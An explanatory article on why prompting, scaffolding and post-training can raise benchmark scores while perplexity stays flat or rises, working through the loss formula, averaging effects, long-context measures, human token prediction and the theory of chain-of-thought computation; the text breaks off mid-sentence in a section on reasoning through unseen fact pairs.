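# Why chain-of-thought, scaffolding and fine-tuning raise task performance without lowering perplexity

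## Loss, perplexity and the kinds of post-training enhancement

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts that text well. For a long time, researchers judged models by how well they predicted text they had not seen, reported as cross-entropy loss or perplexity. Users want other things from a model, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that runs. Researchers measure those with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

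A user can ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, or draw many answers and keep the best. A developer can wrap the model in a program that lets it run code, or train it further on a small set of examples. Each of these techniques can raise benchmark scores a great deal while the loss stays the same or gets worse, so studies that measure progress by loss leave them out. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, to compare more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They explicitly excluded chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and search methods because these improve a model that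 already exists.

### From tokens to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. To measure loss, an evaluator instead runs the model on existing text and records the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that actually came next.

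The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the actual token at position t and q is the model's probability for it, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), and for both measures lower is better.

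Suppose the test text consists of the three tokens "the", "cat" and "slept", and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386 nats per token. The perplexity is the exponential of this average, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

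The formula for perplexity gives values from 1 to infinity, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and infinite when it gives even one correct token a probability of zero. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000, and any useful model must have a lower one.

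A perplexity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Different tokenizers split the same text into different units, so their per-token averages are not comparable. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports results for the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that can read 1,024 tokens at a time, on a fixed set of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate 1,024-token blocks, which leaves tokens near the start of each block with little text before them. It falls to 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that the model nearly always has at least 512 earlier tokens to use. The weights and text are the same in both runs, but the loss differs by about 0.17 nats per token.

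### The floor under the loss

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "My sister's name is" many continuations are possible, and even a perfect predictor could only give each of them its proper share. Write p for the true distribution of the text and q for the model's. The negative logarithm of q splits into two parts:

−log q = −log p + log(p/q).

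Averaged over text drawn from p, the first part is the entropy of the text, H(p), and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model. So

L = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the loss at every context length as the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence. The entropy depends only on the text. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution q is identical to the text's distribution p. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, and the loss contains the first, which penalises a model for giving too little probability to what the text contains.

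The split is exact, but its two parts are hard to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the loss of increasingly large models and took the level where each curve flattened out as an estimate of the entropy. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the estimate was about 3.1 nats per token. For language, they could not get a usable estimate, even with data from the largest models of the time. Any model's loss is still an upper bound on the entropy, and Cagnetta and colleagues use trained models to get such bounds. Comparing models is easier because the entropy is the same for all of them. With enough test text, the difference between two models' losses is the difference between their KL divergences.

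The model with the lowest possible loss is therefore the one that reproduces the statistics of the text, including its mistakes. In an invented example, 80% of the texts in a corpus follow a sentence about a broken mirror with seven years of bad luck, and 20% follow it with broken glass to sweep up. If each continuation is a single token, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50 nats, which equals the entropy. A model that gives the superstition 0.2 and the glass 0.8 has a loss of 1.33 nats. The extra 0.83 nats are KL divergence, which arises here because the model is right more often than the corpus.

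In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for this effect in real models using 817 questions that some people answer falsely. They called a false answer that has high probability in the training text an "imitative falsehood". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, while the largest replied that you get seven years of bad luck. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller, although larger models normally have lower perplexity. The researchers selected 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some of the decline may come from this selection. They ran further experiments to separate the selection effect from imitation of the training text. The models are also old, but the argument from the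 formula does not depend on them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point with the opposite case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly. They also argue that training on error-free text would not eliminate hallucinations. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

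### Base models and what comes after

A base model is one that has only been pre-trained. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that such a model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, shows the base version of a small Ministral model treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

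Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a small set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks and rewards it when a program confirms that the result is correct, for instance by matching a mathematical answer or running software tests. All of these stages change the model's weights. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that putting instructions or examples into the prompt does not change them.

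"Post-training enhancement" is a broader term than "post-training". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use it for any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training, whether or not the weights change. They sort the techniques into five types. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the extra training computation each example needed, as a share of the computation used in pre-training.

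| Type | What it does | Example | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaches a model to use outside programs | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools | about 0.1% |
| Prompting | Changes the input text | A few solved examples, or worked reasoning for the model to follow | none |
| Scaffolding | Runs the model inside a program that structures its work and passes information between calls | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of attempts at a task and learns from failed ones | none |
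| Solution choice | Generates several answers and selects one | A verifier that rates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem | about 0.05% |
| Data | Produces more or better examples for fine-tuning | Minerva, a general model trained further on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% |

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, since an agent scaffold often also generates several candidate solutions. They compare the benefits using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement. Some enhancements require little or no extra training but much more computation in use. They estimate that chain-of-thought prompting multiplies the computation per answer by up to ten, and that LATS multiplied it by about 80 on a programming benchmark.

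This scheme does not list RLVR separately. The closest method it includes is a data enhancement in which a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter runs the solutions, and the model trains on the ones that work.

### Unchanged weights and changed weights

An enhancement's effect on loss depends less on which of the five types it belongs to than on whether it changes the weights of the model that writes the answer.

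A model's loss on a test text depends only on its weights, the text, the tokenizer and the rule for how much context precedes each token. Prompting, sampling several answers and most scaffolds change none of these, so they cannot change the loss. For example, a model's perplexity on Wikipedia is the same whether or not users later give it chain-of-thought prompts.

Perplexity stays constant here because of how it is measured, so it would also stay constant under a technique that did harm. An instruction to answer every question with the word "banana" would ruin a model's score on any benchmark and leave its perplexity unchanged. Constant perplexity therefore doesn't explain how a good prompt works. An explanation has to show why the same weights produce more correct answers under one procedure than under another.

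An evaluator can sometimes score the whole system, including the prompt and scaffold, by placing extra material before the test text. The GPT-2 figures above show that more context can lower the loss with the weights held fixed, and retrieval, which supplies the model with related passages, can lower it in the same way. But this changes the measuring procedure, so the result is no longer comparable with the original figure. Many systems cannot be scored at all because they give no probability for the next token of a test text, such as a Wikipedia article. One example is a program that samples forty answers and returns the most common one.

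Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, by contrast, produce new weights and so a new distribution q. The definition of loss does not determine whether the loss will rise or fall, so it has to be measured, and the result depends on the test text. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on its own examples, since that is what it optimises, but the loss on ordinary text can rise. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of fine-grained differences between models, reports a perplexity more than 4 points higher for the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model than for its base model.

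The split into entropy and KL divergence gives some reason to expect loss to rise. Pre-training has already moved the model towards the corpus, so training towards another target will often move it away again. In the mirror example, fine-tuning the model until it favoured the broken glass would improve its answers but raise its loss from 0.50 to 1.33. Loss can also fall if the further training uses text that resembles the test text, because real base models have not reached the entropy floor.

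Some enhancements combine extra training with methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. A verifier is usually a fine-tuned model, but it only rates candidate solutions, so the model that writes them keeps the same weights and loss. Davidson and colleagues describe a version of Minerva that generates many solutions and submits the most common answer. The vote raised the system's benchmark scores further but could not have affected its loss, so any change in loss came from the extra training on scientific text.

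## Why an average over all tokens hides task ability

Even further training, which changes a model's weights, can make the model far better at a task while barely changing its loss. The loss counts every token of the test text equally, whereas a task score may depend on one token, or on a hundred steps that all have to be right.

### One decisive token

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 nats on a 1,000-token test text, which is a perplexity of 7.389. One token is the answer to a question, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Further training raises that probability to 0.9 and leaves the probabilities of the other 999 tokens unchanged. The loss on the answer falls by 2.2 nats, from 2.303 to 0.105. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the drop is 0.0022 nats, which lowers perplexity from 7.389 to about 7.373. A user who samples an answer now gets the right one 90% of the time instead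 of 10%.

A change of 0.0022 nats is small even compared with the effect of how loss is measured. Overlapping the blocks of text changed GPT-2's loss by more than 70 times as much. The average also doesn't show where the improvement occurred, since making every token 0.22% more probable would lower it by the same amount. The average loss can even rise while the model gets better at the task. If the training that taught the model the answer also raised the loss on each of the other 999 tokens by 0.01 nats, about a 1% cut in each probability, the average loss would rise by 0.0078 nats while accuracy on the question went from 10% to 90%.

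*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task with this structure. Several paths run outward from a central point, and the model receives a shuffled list of the links, the centre and the end point of one path. It must write out the path from the centre to that end point. Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which path leads to the end point. After that, each point has only one outward link, which the model can look up in the list.

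Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples until each fitted its training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy stayed near 1/d, where d is the number of paths, which is the accuracy of a random first step. With five paths, a model that gave each possible first step equal probability and predicted every later step with certainty and correctly would have a loss of 1.609 nats on the first step and zero on the rest. Over a path of 100 steps, its average loss would be 0.016 nats and its perplexity 1.016, close to the minimum of 1, yet it would choose the right path only one time in five. The networks were capable of the task. Even models that started from random weights learned it when the researchers had them write the path backwards from the goal, where no step requires a choice.

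An error can disappear from the average altogether. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a copying task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual network for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. This is a technical condition on how the network encodes the order of tokens, and most methods in common use meet it.
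- The program that runs the model decodes greedily, which means that it always takes the most probable symbol.
- Probabilities have a floor above zero, so no single token can have an infinite loss.

Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, the model miscopies some N-bit string even though its average loss on that string is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is certain of every correct bit when copying the prefixes (γ = 0), its average loss on the miscopied strings tends to zero as N grows.

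The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues that a model gives nearly the same output probabilities for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. Flipping one bit in a string of N bits changes only 1/N of the positions. For large enough N, a model that copies the original string well therefore still produces that string when given the altered one, and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit is large but finite, and averaging divides it by N. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on it would be 13.8 nats, but this would add only 0.0014 nats to an average over 10,000 bits. The gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, shrinks towards zero for the same reason, so training on the failed string does little to correct the mistake.

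Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction with strings of zeros and with the same strings ending in a one. They used a small Transformer trained on copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model that they prompted to copy. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one correctly collapsed in both models, while the losses on the two kinds of string drew closer together. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, but the overall trend held. The theorem guarantees that failures exist beyond some length, but that length depends on the network. They also compute the loss with the model's own earlier outputs as context, whereas the usual loss uses the correct ones.

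### Long texts

Averaging has caused problems in evaluating models on long documents. Many developers have cited low perplexity on texts of 32,000, 128,000 or even millions of tokens as evidence that their models can handle that length. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* that such perplexities had almost no relation to scores on tasks that require reading a long text.

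Fang and colleagues tested two models on LongEval, a benchmark that asks for the number stored in a named line of a long input. In the expected reply, only the number depends on the long input. The words around it repeat the question, so a model that can use only recent text could predict them. Across inputs of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, accuracy closely tracked perplexity on the number but hardly tracked perplexity on the surrounding words.

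Ordinary text has no marked answers, so researchers looked for tokens that depend on distant context. For each token, they took its log-probability given all the preceding text and subtracted its log-probability given only a short stretch just before it. A difference of 2 means that the distant text made the token about 7.4 times as probable. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2, and most were below 0.5.

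LongPPL, an alternative measure, is perplexity computed only over tokens that score above 2 and that a strong evaluator model predicts with a probability above about 0.14. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict whatever the context. The table shows how both measures, computed on the government reports, correlate with various models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

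| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

These models' per-token losses did contain information about task ability, but averaging over all tokens hid it. Giving more weight to context-dependent tokens also helped in training. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books for 200 steps, and the version trained with this weighting scored 46% on LongEval, against 24% with ordinary loss. Most other settings showed smaller gains, and a few scores fell slightly.

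*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity correlates strongly with performance on short-text benchmarks but much more weakly on long-text ones. The survey cites LongPPL and experiments by Lu and colleagues as evidence that perplexity can still be useful for long texts. But selecting tokens by their dependence on distant context does not always help. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B to compare measures of how effective different reasoning strategies are. Two versions of LongPPL reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82. The reasoning chains were short, so distant context had little to add. Which tokens matter depends on the task, so a fixed rule for choosing them will suit some tasks better than others.

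### Small errors over many steps

Many tasks, such as a long calculation or a computer program, can fail at any step, and the score counts only the finished result. If a solution has 100 steps, each with one correct form, and any mistake makes the result wrong, a model that gives each correct step a probability p will succeed with probability p¹⁰⁰ when its output is sampled step by step. With p = 0.99, it succeeds 37% of the time and its loss per step, −log p, is 0.010 nats. With p = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time and its loss is 0.001 nats. A difference of 0.009 nats per step therefore separates a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. If such solutions made up 1% of a test corpus and nothing else changed, the loss on the corpus would fall by only 0.00009 nats.

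In general, if a correct solution has n steps and an average loss of L per step, the probability of success is exp(−nL). Success therefore depends on the total loss, nL, which the average divides by n. Here the totals differ by 0.905 nats, so the success rates differ by a factor of exp(0.905), or 2.47. A measure of divergence over whole responses would keep this total.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If accuracy per step is a constant p, that length is log(0.5)/log(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the length about ten times greater, but the first cut lowers the loss per step by 0.009 nats and the second by only 0.0009. Progress therefore appears to slow when it is measured only by loss or single-step accuracy.

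Real models can do better or worse than this calculation implies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows experimentally that accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that an error rate of 1% per token leads to at least one error in more than 86% of 200-token answers, but they point out that this failure arises while the model is generating. The model may still predict each next step well, in which case a program that checks the work and backtracks could recover a correct solution. The sampling rule also matters. Always taking the most probable step would make both models in the example succeed every time, without changing their losses.

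### Confidence and accuracy

Fang and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging, not to the logarithm of the probability. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging does harm, but argue that loss is flawed even when there is only one token to predict, because it combines how often a model is right with how sure it is.

To separate the two, they consider yes/no questions and a model that is equally confident every time. If the model is right on a share a of the questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, its loss is

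L = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ.

A model that is 90% accurate and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.470 nats. Almost all of this comes from the 10% of questions it gets wrong, each of which has a loss of 4.6 nats. A model that is 85% accurate and always 85% confident has an average loss of 0.423 nats. A developer who chose between them by loss would pick the less accurate one.

That choice is reasonable as a judgement of the probabilities. The first model is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies, so it would badly mislead someone who used that confidence to decide which answers to check. But the first model is better for a user who just takes the more probable answer, because the confidence is irrelevant to them. If a developer reduced the first model's confidence from 99% to 90%, its loss would drop to 0.325 without changing any answers.

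Veličković and colleagues then ask how much more accurate a model must become to justify greater confidence. Setting the old and new losses equal and solving for accuracy gives a curve of equal perplexity. Models above the curve have a lower loss than the original model, and those below it have a higher one. In the example, a model with 99% confidence would need 91.0% accuracy to match the loss of 0.423. Two features of the curves stand out:

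- A model can improve and still look worse. Take a model that guesses at random, with 50% accuracy and 60% confidence. If its confidence rises to 90%, its accuracy must reach 72% before its loss is as low as it was at the start. As confidence approaches 100%, the required accuracy does too.
- A model can get worse and still look better. A model with 90% accuracy but only 60% confidence has a loss of 0.551. One with 80% confidence has the same loss at 76% accuracy, so anything above 76% would count as an improvement.

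Real models are not equally confident on every question, so the researchers also measured how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one in practice. They trained a Transformer on parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the test strings were either new strings in that same range or strings of 128 bits.

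On the familiar lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so ranking the checkpoints by loss put them in almost the right order. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these strings had one of the worst losses and was also among the most confident. Parity is a simple rule, but Transformers are known to extend it poorly to longer strings. Veličković and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, so the reversal may be unusually strong. Their evidence suggests that loss becomes unreliable for choosing between models mainly when the test differs from the training data.

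### People as next-token predictors

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people predict tokens, using two online games built on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. If competence required a low loss, people would have to be good at this.

In the first game, 60 people read a random passage and guessed each next token before seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. Keeping only tokens that were whole words, 62% of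 the total, narrowed the gap considerably, but it also removed many rare names that models predict better than people do.

Perplexity is harder to measure in people because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens. The second game therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 small had generated, and asked how likely each was. Since all probabilities sum to 1, a person's probability for the real token follows from how likely they find every alternative relative to it:

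1/h(y) = Σₓ h(x)/h(y),

where h is the person's probability, y the real token and x runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of alternatives, with a correction for how GPT-2 small had chosen them. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

Shlegeris and colleagues treat this estimate with caution. It assumes that all participants share the same probabilities. Human perplexity could also look too high because participants could choose only among 11 values from 1% to 99%, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally poor at stating calibrated probabilities. Sampling only a few alternatives has the opposite effect, and in tests on language models it made the loss look up to 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) too low. They conclude that human perplexity is probably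 high but don't claim to know its value.

Readers raised further objections to the first version of the study, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence. One noted that people compare Go programs with players who have trained for years, but no one has trained that long at guessing tokens. Another argued that the brain may predict language very well internally even if people can't use this ability in a guessing game. The experiments cannot rule that out because they measured only deliberate guesses.

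Even so, the participants could write coherent text and GPT-2 often could not. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them, including choices of wording and punctuation that make no difference to a reader. Knowledge that few people have also improves prediction.

Up to about 2022, language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better, but among newer, more powerful models the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to the models' superior memory, although they call the evidence preliminary. In a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, for example, a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers have never learned the name or have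 forgotten it. A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also recall the exact words of a passage thousands of words back.

People write, argue and solve problems despite predicting tokens badly, so competence does not require a low loss on web text. A low loss does not guarantee competence either, since GPT-2 small predicted tokens better than people but could do few of the things they can. But people and language models learn in very different ways, so comparing them is little help in judging whether loss can rank one language model against another. Among models with similar training, a lower loss usually goes with higher scores, although two models with equal loss can differ on a given task. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that predicting web text well does not show that a model can plan, because some of its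 advantage over people may come from stored general knowledge.

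## Chain of thought: more computation from the same weights

The same model can score very differently on a task depending on whether it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting changes neither the weights nor the loss, so the gains must come from using the same predictions differently.

### The first experiments

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples precede the real question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first includes the steps: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples and used them for nearly all their mathematics benchmarks.

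Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K. The models are text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

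| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Eight ordinary examples | 33.8 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that the benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they did with ordinary examples. The gains were largest on hard problems, and small or negative on problems that take a single step. The researchers also read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to a correct answer, and found sound reasoning in all but two.

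Some of the improvements that Kojima and colleagues measured depended on whether the final prompt specified the answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with the format specified, but lowered it slightly, from 54.3% to 52.3%, when the final prompt was only "The answer is". The MultiArith gain was more than 55 percentage points with either prompt.

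### The sum over chains

An answer's probability can be written as a sum over the chains that might lead to it. Let q be the question (in earlier formulas it was the model's distribution), a an answer and c a chain of intermediate text. Then

p(a|q) = Σ p(c|q) p(a|q, c),

where the sum runs over all possible chains.

An ideal predictor, whose probabilities were all correct, would satisfy this equation. Sampling a chain from it and then an answer would produce each answer as often as sampling the answer directly, so writing the chain would not improve its answers.

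The equation assumes a fixed context, but a request for step-by-step reasoning changes the context. Texts with worked solutions may end in correct answers more often than texts that give only the answer. If so, even an ideal predictor would do better after the request. A prompt can therefore help by steering the model towards text that is more often correct, as well as by giving it room to compute. The decoding rule also matters. Both research teams decoded greedily, which follows one chain instead of summing over all of them. Sampling many chains and taking a majority vote comes closer to the sum.

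Real models violate the equation badly. Suppose a model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.3. If it instead writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and gets each step right with probability 0.98, it reaches 408 at least 94% of the time. Counting each result as one token, the loss is 1.20 nats on the bare answer and 0.02 on each written step. The weights fix both figures, so the prompt replaces one poor prediction with three good ones without improving any of them. The loss on a test text could change only if the evaluator let the model insert thoughts before the tokens being scored.

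By the same arithmetic, a chain can lower accuracy. If each step were right only 60% of the time, all three would be right 22% of the time, and the model would do better to guess. This fits the failure of the smaller models in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

### A fixed number of layers

A model's direct answer differs from the sum partly because the network can't do enough computation in a single pass to work out the sum. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text collect information from earlier positions and process it in parallel. The number of layers is the same for every question, which limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. Each token the model writes enters the bottom layer as new input, so the next pass can build on a result that took the whole stack to compute.

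Tracking five cups while someone rearranges them n times is a task of this kind. A person does it by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each move. A network that answers immediately has to combine all n moves within its fixed number of layers.

Theorists describe such limits by comparing networks with circuits built from logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in the input length n. Nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. With chains of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

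In intermediate cases, what the model can compute depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) derived the following limits in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None (earlier results) | Only problems in TC⁰, which is not thought to include tracking the cups |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
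| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once, including tracking the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A handful of extra steps therefore adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number would help.

These results assume that the number of digits in each of the network's values can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of what transformers can do also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that collects information from other positions. Each attention unit averages equally over the positions it selects, and a position cannot attend to itself. These proofs also slightly generalise the usual rule for rescaling values between layers. The proofs of what transformers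 cannot do hold with or without these changes to the architecture. The claim that steps add power depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the next larger class of circuit problems.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes fixed-precision numbers, which are closer to the 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic of real models. It proves that without a chain of thought, such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. AC⁰ excludes parity, the odd-or-even task that Veličković and colleagues used. With T steps, where T is polynomial in n, the transformers can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

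The proof turns a circuit into a chain of thought. The network's position information stores the type of each gate and the location of its two inputs. At every step, attention fetches the two input values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as its next token. The model can work through a circuit of any depth this way, one gate at a time. The proof allows a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths.

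Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four problems, including a version of the cups task. Without a chain, accuracy on the cups task mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Models trained to write each intermediate arrangement could solve it. Those models had also received more information in training, so the researchers added a control group that learned to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not read them back as input. On the cups task and the two other problems thought to need serial work, the models that wrote a chain always did better than the control group, and the advantage was largest when the network had few layers.

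The theorems describe what some choice of weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that a network with dozens of layers can't solve a four-step school problem without a chain of thought. We therefore can't use them to predict how much chain of thought will raise scores on GSM8K.

### Facts that never appear together

A second problem comes from the training text, and a deeper network would not help with it. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) start with the question of what the climate is in France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about France name Paris as the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but pages about France seldom describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two relationships it has seen often, whereas a direct answer requires one it has rarely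 seen.

An invented example with numbers shows the size of the effect. Let A mean that a garden lies on granite, B that its soil is acidic and C that blueberries thrive there. Geology texts discuss A with B, and gardening texts discuss B with C, but no text mentions A and C together. Suppose that p(B|A) = 0.9, p(C|B) = 0.9 and p(C|not B) = 0.2, and that granite affects blueberries only through the soil. Chaining through B gives

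p(C|A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

A model that has to answer directly has no examples of A and C together to draw on, so its guess moves towards the overall frequency of C. If 30% of gardens have acidic soil, that frequency is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Next-token training doesn't correct the direct guess, because A and C never occur together in the corpus and the loss therefore never depends on the model's estimate of C given A. The model could have the lowest possible loss on that corpus and still answer 0.41. The same weights give the better estimate when the model writes the step about soil. A single sampled chain ends at either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on which soil the model writes, and only the average over many chains is 0.83.

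Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a line, where the training data show only neighbouring pairs. Their model minimises cross-entropy plus a term that pulls its probabilities towards equal values. For any two non-neighbouring variables, estimates that pass through the variables in between have less bias than direct estimates.

They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed only part of a world, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The test was to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. The results depended on the training samples:

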